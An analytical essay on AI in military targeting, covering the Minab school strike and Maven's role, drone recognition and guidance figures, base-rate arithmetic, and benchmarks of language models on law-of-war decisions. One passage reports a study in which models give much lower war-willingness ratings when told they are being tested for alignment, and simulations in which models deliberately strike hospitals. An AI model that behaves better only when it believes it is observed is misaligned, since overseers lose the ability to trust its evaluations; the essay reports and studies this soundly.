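The Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports in one program, which staff also use to plan strikes. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, senior officials said the Pentagon relied on it in Iran to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Hudson, a commentator, writes that it supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes there. It therefore probably played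 some part in the Minab strike, but these accounts do not show what that part was.

Maven probably did not propose the school as a target. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, while the Minab base was a fixed site that had probably been on Central Command's list for years. Staff may instead have used Maven to move an old record quickly through the remaining steps. Just Security warns that such software can make an outdated classification look like the result of careful analysis.

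Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. This reasonably answers the charge that Maven created the wrong record, but it does not explain why some users expected Maven to check it. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people have missed. Erfan treats these functions as a fix for the gap that contributed to the strike. They show that Palantir could build such a check, but they do not prove that the earlier version malfunctioned.

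Maven also uses Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, which was then in a public dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Albergotti says Claude scans and summarises documents. According to The New York Times, it works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that the military was using Claude extensively in Iran, but not to draw up target lists.

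Claude may still influence which targets the military attacks, because an officer can turn a "point of interest" into a target. None of these accounts shows that Claude handled the Minab record, and the military may not be able to find out whether it did. When Airwars asked about American strikes in Iraq and Syria in 2024, a spokesperson said the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning.

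### Where people could have caught the mistake

American doctrine requires staff to confirm a building's current use before they add it to a strike list. According to Just Security, the process probably failed at this stage. The mistake could also have been caught at earlier and later stages.

| Step | What could have revealed the school | Why it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Maintaining the database | The 2019 note and later reviews of the site | The note was in an unconnected tool, and nobody updated the database after the reviews |
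| Listing protected places | An entry on the no-strike list | The list was out of date |
| Preparing the target | Comparing the DIA's data with recent satellite images | Central Command used the old data, for reasons that are not public |
| Approving the strike list | Alerts that the intelligence needed checking again | Senior commanders bypassed them |
| Legal review | Asking how old the evidence was | The record described a military building |
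| Final review, a day or two before | Comparing old and new images | Reviewers normally ask for this only if they notice something odd |
| Launch | Someone watching the school | No public account mentions anyone doing so |

The analyst who recognised the school was in a similar position to the screeners in the Uruzgan case, whose reports of children became distorted on the way to the commander. In Minab, the information stayed in the wrong computer system for seven years.

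People later in the process may also have assumed that someone before them had checked. Military planners made that assumption before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The CIA had supplied the target, and its director, George Tenet, later told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's workforce was spread thin. The DIA had similar limits, and Iran's navy had not been one of its main priorities before becoming a top target once the war began.

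### A slower review of the same file

More time would not have helped reviewers much if they had looked only at the same file. Albergotti points out that people with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new images.

Adding more reviewers would have had the same limitation. If five people each independently catch 80 per cent of mistakes, only 0.2⁵ of the mistakes, or about one in 3,000, will get past all five. But if all five depend on a file that contains no sign of a school, none of them will find the school, however carefully they read.

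The alerts about old intelligence were the one useful clue. A reviewer with enough time could have responded by requesting a recent image. If such a check took an hour, 25 analysts could have checked 1,000 targets in five eight-hour days. The senators say the administration spent weeks planning the war, so there may have been time for these checks. However, the order for such a large opening attack reportedly came only in the last days of February, and The New Arab says analysts could not update everything before the strikes began.

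Commanders could also have first attacked the targets they had recent information about and left the others until someone had checked them. Waiting would have been some military disadvantage, since the Guards might have moved boats and people out of the base. But the buildings would still have been there a few days later, so the attack was much less urgent than one to help a patrol under fire.

### An automated check against current images

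Software could have compared a recent satellite image of the Minab site with one from when analysts created the record. The differences would have included the new fence, the entrances and the painted sports field. According to Albergotti, the military already had such software, but staff normally used it only after a person had noticed an anomaly. Running it on every target would have made that first step unnecessary. It is unclear whether anyone requested a comparison for Minab.

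A simpler check might also have worked. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a proposal to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Such a check would therefore very likely have produced a warning about the school. It would have been more likely to identify the school than a slower reading of the file because it would have used information from outside the file.

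A check that would catch the Minab school is easier to design in hindsight. Applied to a whole target list, the same check would also flag many real military sites, because bases get new fences and fresh paint too. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 old targets have become civilian, and the software flags nine of them along with a fifth of the other 990. Analysts then have 207 warnings to examine, of which nine are correct. At an hour per target, this takes about a fifth as long as checking the whole list by hand, and it would find nine of the ten mistakes.

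This works only if someone examines the warnings. A picture of a playground is harder to dismiss than a notice about the age of the data, but commanders had already bypassed alerts in February and might have bypassed these warnings too. A safer design would keep a flagged target off the strike list until a named person had checked it and recorded why they cleared it.

### The legal dispute

Just Security considers an attack on a working school, on its face, a breach of the duty of distinction. But it notes that the United States regards an attack as lawful if those responsible reasonably and in good faith believed the target was military. On that view, the case depends on whether it was reasonable to rely on such an old record.

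The duty of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, as Human Rights Watch (2026) stresses. According to Just Security's analysis, the school was at a fixed site and its conversion was visible in unclassified satellite images. This makes it difficult to defend the strike by arguing that less verification is feasible on the first day of a war, with a thousand targets to prepare. The reported warnings weaken that defence further, since commanders apparently knew that the intelligence needed checking.

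Whether anyone committed a war crime is a separate question. The United States is not a party to the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court. According to Just Security, a prosecution under the treaty would probably fail because it requires intent and knowledge, not just negligence, and commanders probably would not be criminally responsible for their subordinates' mistake without evidence that someone had specifically warned them about it. CNN's reporting provides only part of that evidence, because a commander could not tell from a warning that a whole list is old that one building is a school.

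The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reached a harsher conclusion in September. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Minab and in a strike that killed 22 people at and around a sports complex in Lamerd, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). For Minab, the mission named the crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Amnesty International (2026) had raised a similar possibility in March and used the word "recklessly". Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether ignoring an obvious risk is enough for a war crime, or whether someone must have known that the target was civilian. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. The mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

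Just Security suggests dereliction of duty under American military law as a more realistic charge. Prosecutors would have to show that a service member neglected a duty they knew or should have known about, but not that anyone meant to hit a school. That would still be difficult if the failure was spread across several agencies and many years, and no single person was clearly responsible for correcting the record.

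Iran's conduct is also in dispute. The introduction to *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (Boothby, 2026) raises the question of why Iran would put a school next to a military facility. Amnesty International said that Iran must, as far as feasible, move civilians away from military targets. Even if Iran failed in that duty, American forces had to check what they were attacking.

Legal arguments over the strike continued into December. In November, Amann and Dannenbaum began a new examination of the evidence in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (2026). In December, Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, reported that a lawsuit had been filed (*Minab school massacre lawsuit sparks call for justice*, 2026).

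### Central Command's changes

After a notable strike, DIA analysts normally study all the relevant images and intelligence to work out what happened. As of early July, the Pentagon had not asked them to do so for Minab, according to Cohen. One US official said that the independent investigation replaced this step. Other sources said that both could have been done at the same time, and that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews. Commanders still attacking Iran could therefore have missed information that might have helped them avoid another mistake.

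Central Command has nevertheless changed how it checks targets. It worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the Maven software, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity and follow stricter procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

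Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that human commanders still decide whether to strike. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has published a test of how many outdated targets the new checks find, or how many false warnings they produce. Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a school and an analyst removes the building from one strike list, someone still has to change the original record, or the school could appear on the next list. The DIA is moving to a newer database, but The Decoder reports that the transition is behind schedule.

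## How well machines tell civilian from military targets

The checks that Central Command added after the Minab strike use software to help analysts tell military buildings from civilian ones. How well software can do this depends on which part of the job it is given. Suppose a drone's camera shows a pickup truck with a long tube in the back. Recognition means correctly labelling the objects as a pickup and a tube. Judging status means working out whether the tube is a mortar or a drainpipe, and whether the driver is a fighter. If the tube is a mortar, someone still has to weigh the advantage of destroying it against the expected harm to people at a nearby bus stop.

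Recognition is the easiest of these tasks to test, because a tester can compare the software's label with what was in the picture. Testing a judgement of status requires knowing who the driver really was, and in war often nobody finds out. Weighing harm against advantage has no agreed correct answer, since even experienced officers disagree widely about how many deaths a target justifies. Most published figures on machine performance therefore cover recognition, or how often drones hit what they aim at. The tests of legal judgement described below give language models written scenarios, so the models do not have to work out what a blurred image shows.

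### Recognising military equipment

Software that correctly labels a tank has usually found a military object, because civilians rarely drive tanks. But software can correctly label a pickup truck or a man with a spade without establishing whether the truck or the man is military or civilian.

Lewis and Ilachinski cite a 2021 report that Chinese software identified American military aircraft on runways with 92 per cent accuracy. Aircraft on runways are large and stand in the open, at places analysts already know. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers of an American army corps correctly identified tanks about 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for the Maven software. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in snow, which is a reason to ask under what conditions any accuracy figure was measured. The Maven figures are for software from almost three years ago, so they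 do not show whether people or machines would do better today.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, covered by Breaking Defense (2025), provides newer figures, drawing on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It reports that recognition software on drones can pick out targets about 1 kilometre away in combat and 2 kilometres away in the best conditions, up from 300 metres. These distances do not show how often the software labels targets correctly. The paper also says that the software can see through decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but needs constant retraining as the enemy adapts.

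### Drones that guide themselves to the target

Radio jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot just before impact. In the most common form of self-guidance, the pilot chooses a target on the screen and the software follows it, so the drone can complete the attack without a signal. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. One or two drones can then achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine.

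How much self-guidance improves accuracy depends on how often pilots hit their targets without it. An unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that pilots flying drones manually hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. Compared with that rate, self-guidance would make a hit 1.4 to 2.7 times as likely. CSIS puts the gain at three to four times. The difference may come from jamming or pilot skill, which vary along the front.

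Figures for individual products are more impressive but less reliable. A Ukrainian module called TFL-1 takes over guiding a drone for the last 400 to 500 metres, and all of its first ten test launches hit their targets, according to RBC-Ukraine, which cites Le Monde. But a module that hits only three times in four would still score ten out of ten in about one in 18 such series. A soldier involved in the trials said that TFL-1 could follow a moving target from 400 metres. A drone operator from another brigade, however, told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting system his unit had tried was "raw, unfinished tech" and struggled with vehicles on uneven ground.

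All these figures measure how often drones hit the chosen target, so a strike counts as a success even if the pilot mistook a farmer's tractor for an army vehicle. Better guidance can protect bystanders by reducing the number of drones that crash elsewhere, though CSIS notes that precision is "not very high" and that Ukrainian forces accept a hit within a reasonable radius. That may be accurate enough in an empty field, but not in a street with bystanders nearby.

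The figures also give little support to the idea that software recognises targets better than pilots do. Vitaliy Goncharuk, former chair of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told Euromaidan Press that Russia solved the same problem by connecting drones to their pilots with fibre-optic cable, which proved far more effective than AI. The cable restores the pilot's picture and control but doesn't improve recognition, which suggests that jamming caused many of the misses.

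### Drones that choose what to hit

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. In Kramer (2026), *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Ukrainian officers and drone experts say that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station and select the exact target itself on arrival. The drone's code reportedly showed that its makers had trained it to recognise objects such as propane tanks.

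The investigators found no antenna through which a pilot could have steered the drone, but they found a camera and a small commercial Nvidia computer. The computer was not encrypted, so they could read the code and see the terrain images that the drone used to navigate. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's article, notes that the article shows wreckage from similar drones but not from the one that killed the three people. The evidence for autonomy is strong, though it comes from one side in the war.

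The people who programmed the drone chose a petrol station as its target. Local air defence officials say that Russia has aimed these test drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. The drone was trained to recognise objects, but its operators decided whether those objects were civilian or military. Software that recognised every propane tank correctly would have made the attacks more effective, but not more lawful unless the fuel served the army.

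In an earlier test, drones did not have to tell civilian from military targets. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarises a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer says that ten autonomous drones flew towards the front near Bakhmut two years earlier, with instructions to destroy whatever they encountered. They killed two Russian soldiers. Such an instruction can be lawful only where the attacker has good reason to believe that no civilians are present, so the test does not show how the drones would perform among civilians.

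Some weapons with similar abilities are now in use on a large scale. A defence source told Janes in September 2026 that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 Hornets, drones with a range of over 200 kilometres, at targets inside Russia in three months. Most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting, but it is unclear from this how often an operator had already picked the target. If the software locked on to the wrong vehicle in 1 per cent of those AI-guided strikes, it made more than 50 such mistakes. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* repeats a Russian Telegram channel's claim that the Hornet succeeds more than 80 per cent of the time, but the channel is in a poor position to know how many drones Ukraine launched or what each was meant to hit.

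### Why 95 per cent accuracy can produce mostly wrong identifications

Suppose software examines 10,000 people in a town, and correctly flags 95 per cent of the fighters and correctly clears 95 per cent of the civilians. The chance that a flagged person is a fighter then depends on how many of the 10,000 are fighters.

| Fighters among 10,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged |
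|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 32% |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 84% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 500 | 98% |

The software is equally good in every row. What changes is the number of civilians it has to clear, and 5 per cent of a very large group can easily outnumber 95 per cent of a small one. If *b* is the share of fighters in the population, *h* the chance of flagging a fighter and *f* the chance of flagging a civilian, then:

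share of flags that are correct = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

With 100 fighters, *b* is 0.01 and about 16 per cent of the people flagged are fighters. To reduce civilians to one in ten of those flagged, the software would have to correctly clear about 99.9 per cent of civilians instead of 95. A single accuracy figure can hide this problem, because a program that called everyone in the town a civilian would be 99 per cent accurate without ever finding a fighter.

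The arithmetic is the same for people. A sentry who was right about 95 per cent of fighters and 95 per cent of civilians would also pick out 495 civilians in the third row. But sentries don't usually examine a whole town. They look at the few people who have already attracted suspicion, and if half of those are fighters, only 5 per cent of the people they pick out will be civilians. Software is cheap enough to run on everyone, so a military that adopts it may move from the first row of the table to the third without noticing. (Lavender's reported error rate of 10 per cent is a share of the people it marked, so it already includes this effect.)

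An equally accurate second check based on independent evidence would reduce the 590 people flagged in the third row to about 90 fighters and 25 civilians.

Face recognition could help to establish people's status by identifying them, but it has a similar problem. Wood and colleagues report that the American company Clearview AI, which claims to hold 2 billion pictures from Russian social media, offered its system to Ukraine. They say the system's overall reliability is unclear. Even if such a system wrongly matched two strangers only once in a million comparisons, searching for one face among 2 billion pictures would produce about 2,000 false matches.

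### Language models that choose targets

Militaries are also trying out language models as planning aids. These models differ greatly from the small image-recognition programs on drones, and Wood and colleagues warn that a criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another. Good results with one kind also often do not show that another works well.

Language models answer questions about the written rules quite well. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on the American law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics regulations. The best, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, answered 95.4 per cent correctly, and the weakest 81.1 per cent. Most of the models were old or small, so current ones would probably do better.

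One question describes a valuable target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer restates the rules on proportionality and precautions. Choosing it does not require deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive, which is what a commander needs to know. Another question is about the financial disclosures of senior officers. A high score therefore shows that a model can pick the right rule from three options, but not that it can apply the rule to a target.

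In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested what language models do when they can order strikes themselves. In each simulation, one model played all six countries in a crisis over 14 turns. Each turn, every country could take up to three actions from a list of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. The list included five military targets, five dual-use ones, such as a railway station, and five civilian ones, such as a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models.

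To measure tolerance of civilian harm, Drinkall gave each dual-use and civilian target a simulated casualty value equal to the average number of civilian deaths in three real attacks on similar places. The values ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area.

| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | about two-thirds | about one-third | about one-sixth |
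| Strikes on civilian targets per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Strikes on dual-use targets per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average casualty value, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Average casualty value, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

Strikes on civilian targets varied widely between models, but with 30 simulations of each, only the difference in number between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 was statistically clear. The models attacked dual-use targets about equally often. Changing the setting from the South China Sea to eastern Europe or the Middle East had no clear effect on strikes on civilian targets. Each target had a fixed value, so the rise in the average over time means the models shifted to deadlier kinds of target as the crisis continued.

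These strikes were deliberate choices rather than misidentifications, because the list named the hospital as a hospital. Strikes on civilian targets were rare even for LLaMA-3.1, given that the six countries could take up to 252 actions between them in one simulation. But even one deliberate attack on a working hospital is a grave breach of the law.

The simulations provide less evidence about harm where military and civilian targets are mixed. Military targets had no casualty value, so an attack on a weapons factory counted as harmless even if the factory stood among houses. The values also could not reflect warnings or the time of day, which can determine whether a real strike kills anyone. No people played the game, so we can't tell whether officers with the same 30 options would have attacked fewer hospitals.

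### Newer models and harder scenarios

All three of Drinkall's models are now old. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine others, most of them newer, in January and February 2026. It used 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. The scenarios include human shields, dual-use infrastructure and military targets next to protected buildings. Three experts in military law wrote checklists for judging the answers, and a panel of three language models applied them.

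| Models | Recommendations that complied with the law |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% |
| Three large open models | 75.6–82.2% |
| Three small models | 31.0–38.5% |

The percentages are shares of the occasions when a legal limit applied, so even the best model broke the law on about one in 12 such occasions. Of all violations, 38 per cent involved disproportionate force, 27 per cent attacks on protected sites and 19 per cent indiscriminate attacks on civilians. When a model broke a rule, its response usually didn't mention that the rule applied. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals with no indication in their responses that hospitals have special protection.

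The small models matter because they can run on a laptop near the front, without a connection to a data centre. Engineers can make them faster by storing their internal numbers with less precision. At the lowest precision Li and colleagues tested, compliance fell to between 7.5 and 14.5 per cent, and the models still rarely decided within five seconds.

The task was also harder in towns. On a separate score for the quality of military decisions, where 1 is perfect, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.94 in open country to 0.80 in towns, and the weakest model fell from 0.33 to 0.11. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the presence of civilians and protected buildings. Their urban scenarios may also have been harder in other ways.

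The three models on the judging panel, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the nine tested, which is a weakness of the study. They ranked first, second and fourth. Majority voting and detailed checklists limit favouritism, but human judges would have made the ranking more convincing. The gap between the large and small models is too wide for favouritism to explain.

Models may also behave differently when they are told that they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war in 32 situations on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 20.7. Adding one sentence that said this was a test of their alignment with human values lowered the average to 7.3, and every model's score fell.

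The extra sentence mainly reduced the weight that models gave to the likelihood of winning and to support at home. Any change in the relative weight they gave to civilian deaths was too small to distinguish from chance. Chupilkin asked about starting wars, so the result cannot be used to correct a score for choosing targets. But it makes a model's good behaviour in an obvious legal test weaker evidence of how it would behave in a headquarters.

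### Software designed to protect civilians

Operators can also use recognition software to find reasons not to attack. Lewis and Ilachinski considered alerts for passers-by and misidentified vehicles in the Kabul strike. They also propose a program that compares the images used for a collateral damage estimate with the latest ones. Two extra cars outside a house could mean that guests have arrived since the planners counted the residents. Another program would search for the red cross, the red crescent and other protective symbols, and alert the operator or the chain of command if it found one.

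Lewis and Ilachinski say that field experiments by the Australian armed forces showed the symbol detector was useful, but they give no detection rate. The detector would miss a clinic with no emblem on its roof, and a school would not normally carry one. An emblem also does not prove that a building is still protected, because fighters may be misusing it, so a person would have to look into each alert.

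False alarms do much less harm when software warns a crew about civilians than when it picks targets. If an alert wrongly reports a person in a courtyard, the crew loses time and perhaps the target, but a civilian wrongly labeled as a fighter may die. The makers of a protective alert can therefore set it to respond to weak evidence.

Suppose an air force plans 1,000 strikes, and in 50 of them someone has entered the target area without the planners noticing. The crews spot the person in 20 cases. An alert that detects 80 per cent of such people would catch 24 of the other 30, for a total of 44. If it also gave false alarms in 10 per cent of the remaining 950 strikes, crews would have to check 95 target areas for people who were not there. If crews came to rely on the alert and stopped looking for themselves, the total would fall to 40, still twice as many as they spotted unaided. But an alert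 that detected only 30 per cent of the people could leave civilians worse off, because if crews stopped looking, it would catch only 15 people, compared with the 20 that crews spotted unaided.

The obstacle may be a lack of demand more than technology. In 2022, Lewis and Ilachinski found that militaries were not buying equipment for its value in protecting civilians, and that they had adopted even precision weapons because these destroyed military targets more effectively. The changes to Maven after Minab are a partial exception.

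### What a fair comparison of people and machines would need

A useful trial would give the software and the people the same images, background information and time. It would use the mix that attackers face, with many more civilians than fighters, and include bad weather, decoys and places that were not in the software's training data. The people should be trained operators, some at the end of a long shift. They should have a working video link, unless the trial is meant to measure resistance to jamming.

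The organisers would need to know independently who and what was in each scene. They could stage scenes with actors and vehicles, or use old footage of places that investigators later visited. Footage labelled by the force that carried out the attack would not be enough, because if soldiers had recorded a farmer as an insurgent, a person or machine that correctly called him a civilian would be marked wrong.

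A comparison of analysts and software would have to report separately how many fighters each misses and how many civilians each wrongly flags. Suppose that, in a town with 100 fighters and 9,900 civilians, analysts find 80 of the fighters and wrongly flag 2 per cent of the civilians, or 198 people. The software finds 90 fighters and wrongly flags 4 per cent of the civilians, or 396 people. It finds more fighters but endangers twice as many civilians, perhaps only because its makers set it to flag people on weaker evidence. For a fair comparison, they should raise its threshold until it also finds 80 fighters, and then count the wrongly flagged civilians again.

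Such a trial would have to be large, because the errors that matter most should be rare. If one side of the comparison wrongly flagged 1 per cent of civilians and the other 2 per cent, researchers would need about 2,300 civilian cases for each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. This assumes that the two sides saw different scenes. Ten or even a hundred successful launches are too few to settle the question.

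Militaries will mostly use people and software together, so the trial should also test operators who see the software's answer, and compare them with operators and software working alone. Scenarios for language models should look as much like ordinary work as possible. There are no agreed answers when the task is to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, but the organisers could still measure whether people and machines are consistent, and whether they accept fewer deaths for a less valuable target.

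## The case for and against autonomous targeting

No armed force has published a comparison of civilian harm under autonomous and human targeting, so both sides rely on indirect evidence. Supporters of autonomous weapons mostly point to the mistakes soldiers make, while opponents point to judgments they say machines cannot make.

### Fear, fatigue and haste

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has made the best-known case for autonomy. Soldiers sometimes attack civilians because they are frightened, exhausted, angry or rushed. A machine is none of these things, so if it recognises targets as well as a soldier does, it should attack fewer civilians. Arkin does not expect machines to be perfect, and has supported a moratorium on using them until they do better than people. Deptula, a retired lieutenant general of the US Air Force, adds hunger and lack of sleep to the list in *An Operational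 Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*. He thinks autonomous weapons could apply force more ethically than any other means.

One of Arkin's examples is the Vincennes, whose crew misread correct data because they expected an attack. Few other cases support Arkin's argument as well. In the Patriot shooting, the first mistake was in the software. The people behind the Minab strike relied on old information, and a machine without fear or fatigue would have hit the same school if it had used the same file. Nobody has worked out what share of misidentifications come from fear or tiredness, so the argument might apply to most of them or to a minority. It does not apply to collateral damage that a commander accepted in advance.

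Opponents object that human failure does not show that machines do better. The objection is sound, because Arkin's conclusion depends on machines recognising targets as well as soldiers do. Machines also have their own weaknesses. For example, snow made the Maven software far worse at identifying tanks, whereas a tired soldier can still recognise one in snow.

### A weapon that can wait

Arkin also argues that soldiers shoot when in doubt because waiting to be sure could get them killed. A robot has no life to protect, so its makers can program it to hold fire until the evidence is better, even if the enemy then destroys it.

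This argument fits the checkpoint shootings in Afghanistan. A machine at the barrier could have let a driver who missed the warnings come much closer before anyone had to decide whether to fire. But a soldier in a bunker operating a robot could have done the same. The benefit comes from keeping soldiers out of danger, which doesn't require a weapon that chooses its own targets.

Deptula also argues that aircraft without crews can stay over a target longer, which leaves more time to be sure of it. The remotely piloted drones over Afghanistan already had that time, yet in 2010 and 2011 their attacks harmed civilians far more often than attacks by manned aircraft. The drone crew watching the Uruzgan convoy were safe but feared for the soldiers on the ground. An autonomous weapon guarding those soldiers would raise the same problem, since holding fire would put the soldiers at risk if the threat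 were real.

Many weapons now in use can't wait long. A small one-way drone with ten minutes of battery left has to hit something or crash. Its makers could program it to crash in a field when the target is uncertain, but the army that bought it wants it to hit targets. Deptula also praises autonomy for shortening the time between finding a target and attacking it. A commander can use the same technology to act faster or to wait longer, but has a strong reason to act faster when the enemy is also speeding up.

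### Comparing rates of wrongful attack

Larry Lewis, the CNA analyst who worked on the Afghan casualty studies, thinks the UN debate has focused too much on who makes the final decision. He argues that civilians need protection from mistaken attacks whether a person or a machine makes the mistake, so states should judge autonomous weapons by how often they attack the wrong people compared with other weapons. Lewis draws on the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who argue that autonomous weapons pose no moral dilemma if they put non-combatants at less risk than human fighters do.

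Lewis also argues that, because the duty of precautions covers the choice of weapons, using autonomous weapons might count as a feasible precaution if they had a lower rate of mistaken attacks. A commander who had them available but sent a crewed aircraft might then be breaking the law. Schmitt and Thurnher, who were then teaching law at the US Naval War College, similarly warned in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that a ban based on speculation about future weapons could rule out a way to reduce harm to civilians.

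The standard has real merits. It applies the same test to people and machines, and the answer could go either way. But a rate of mistakes per attack leaves out how many attacks there are. If *N* is the number of attacks, *w* the share that are wrongful and *c* the average number of civilians each wrongful attack kills, then:

deaths from wrongful attacks = *N* × *w* × *c*

Suppose that air crews carry out 1,000 attacks, of which 5 per cent, or 50, are wrongful. An autonomous weapon is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, but it is so cheap that commanders carry out 4,000 attacks, of which 80 are wrongful. If each wrongful attack kills the same number of people, the autonomous weapon kills more civilians despite its lower error rate once commanders carry out more than 2.5 times as many attacks, 2.5 being the ratio of the two error rates.

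Opponents have long warned that if autonomy makes attacks cheaper, militaries may carry out more of them. Supporters agree that attacks would be cheaper, but count this as an advantage. Schmitt and Thurnher cite an estimate that it takes at least 55 people to operate one Predator drone, and expect more autonomous systems to need fewer. Deptula wants large numbers of inexpensive uncrewed aircraft to make up for the shrinking American fleet. When the Gospel software made targets easier to find, Israel produced far more of them.

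Deptula answers that the side that attacks faster wins sooner, which reduces casualties on both sides. That is possible, but the essay gives no example of a war where this happened. Israel bombed Gaza at an exceptional pace in October 2023, and the war lasted about two more years. Civilian deaths per military result achieved might be a fairer measure than mistakes per attack, because extra attacks would then count in a weapon's favour only if they accomplished something.

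Someone also has to measure the rate of wrongful attacks. If a weapon carries out 300 attacks and investigators find that none was wrongful, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent. But they would have to establish who was hit in all 300, and air forces seldom examine strike sites on the ground. The result would hold only for places like those where the weapon had been used.

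Lewis compares autonomous weapons with self-driving cars, which a 2015 study found were five times as likely to crash as ordinary cars, although the other driver was at fault every time. Lewis concludes that obeying the rules is not enough, and that a weapon should avoid civilian deaths even when the law would excuse them. The study also shows how hard it is to establish whether a machine is safer. Its researchers, Brandon Schoettle and Michael Sivak, warned that the self-driving cars had driven too few miles to rule out that they were safer than ordinary cars, even though they had covered more than a million miles on public roads, where the police record crashes and everyone agrees on what a crash is.

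Lewis's comparison covers mistakes, so it leaves out deliberate attacks on civilians. The drone strike that killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would not count as a mistake, because the drone seems to have gone where its operators sent it.

### Precision and competition with rivals

Deptula expects autonomy to make weapons more precise, which would allow smaller explosive charges or none. In the late 1990s Deptula commanded the air patrols over northern Iraq, where Iraqi forces placed anti-aircraft weapons beside legally protected sites. The patrols destroyed some of these weapons with inert bombs, which do damage by impact alone. The example is good evidence for the value of precision but not for autonomy, because pilots dropped the bombs.

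Deptula also says that autonomous weapons cannot be indiscriminate, because by definition they select their targets. But a weapon that attacks every moving person also selects its targets, and it is indiscriminate. The legal test is whether an attacker can direct the weapon at a specific military objective, which depends on how well the weapon selects targets.

The argument that states need autonomous weapons to compete is more serious. Russia and China are developing them, and Deptula thinks a country that gives them up invites attack and may lose. Schmitt and Thurnher add that an enemy can jam the link between a drone and its pilot, and that future combat may be too fast for people to follow. These are strong reasons for states to want autonomous weapons, but they don't show that civilians would be safer. Jamming is also a weaker reason than it seems, because most self-guiding drones in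 Ukraine overcome much of it while a pilot still picks the target.

### One fault in many weapons

Opponents of autonomous targeting argue that a rare software fault could kill a great many people before anyone stopped it. Every copy of a program has the same faults, and an army may launch thousands of copies in a week, whereas a tired analyst's mistakes usually affect only the few cases that analyst is handling.

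An average error rate would conceal this danger. Suppose two weapons each carry out 1,000 attacks per campaign. With the first, each attack has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrongful, so a campaign will have about ten wrongful attacks, and fewer than one campaign in 500 will have more than 20. With the second, every attack is correct unless a shared fault appears, which happens in one campaign in 100 and makes all 1,000 attacks wrongful. The second weapon also averages ten wrongful attacks per campaign, but an army that used it in 50 campaigns would have a 60 per cent chance of never seeing one. If it saw none, it would probably regard the weapon as perfect.

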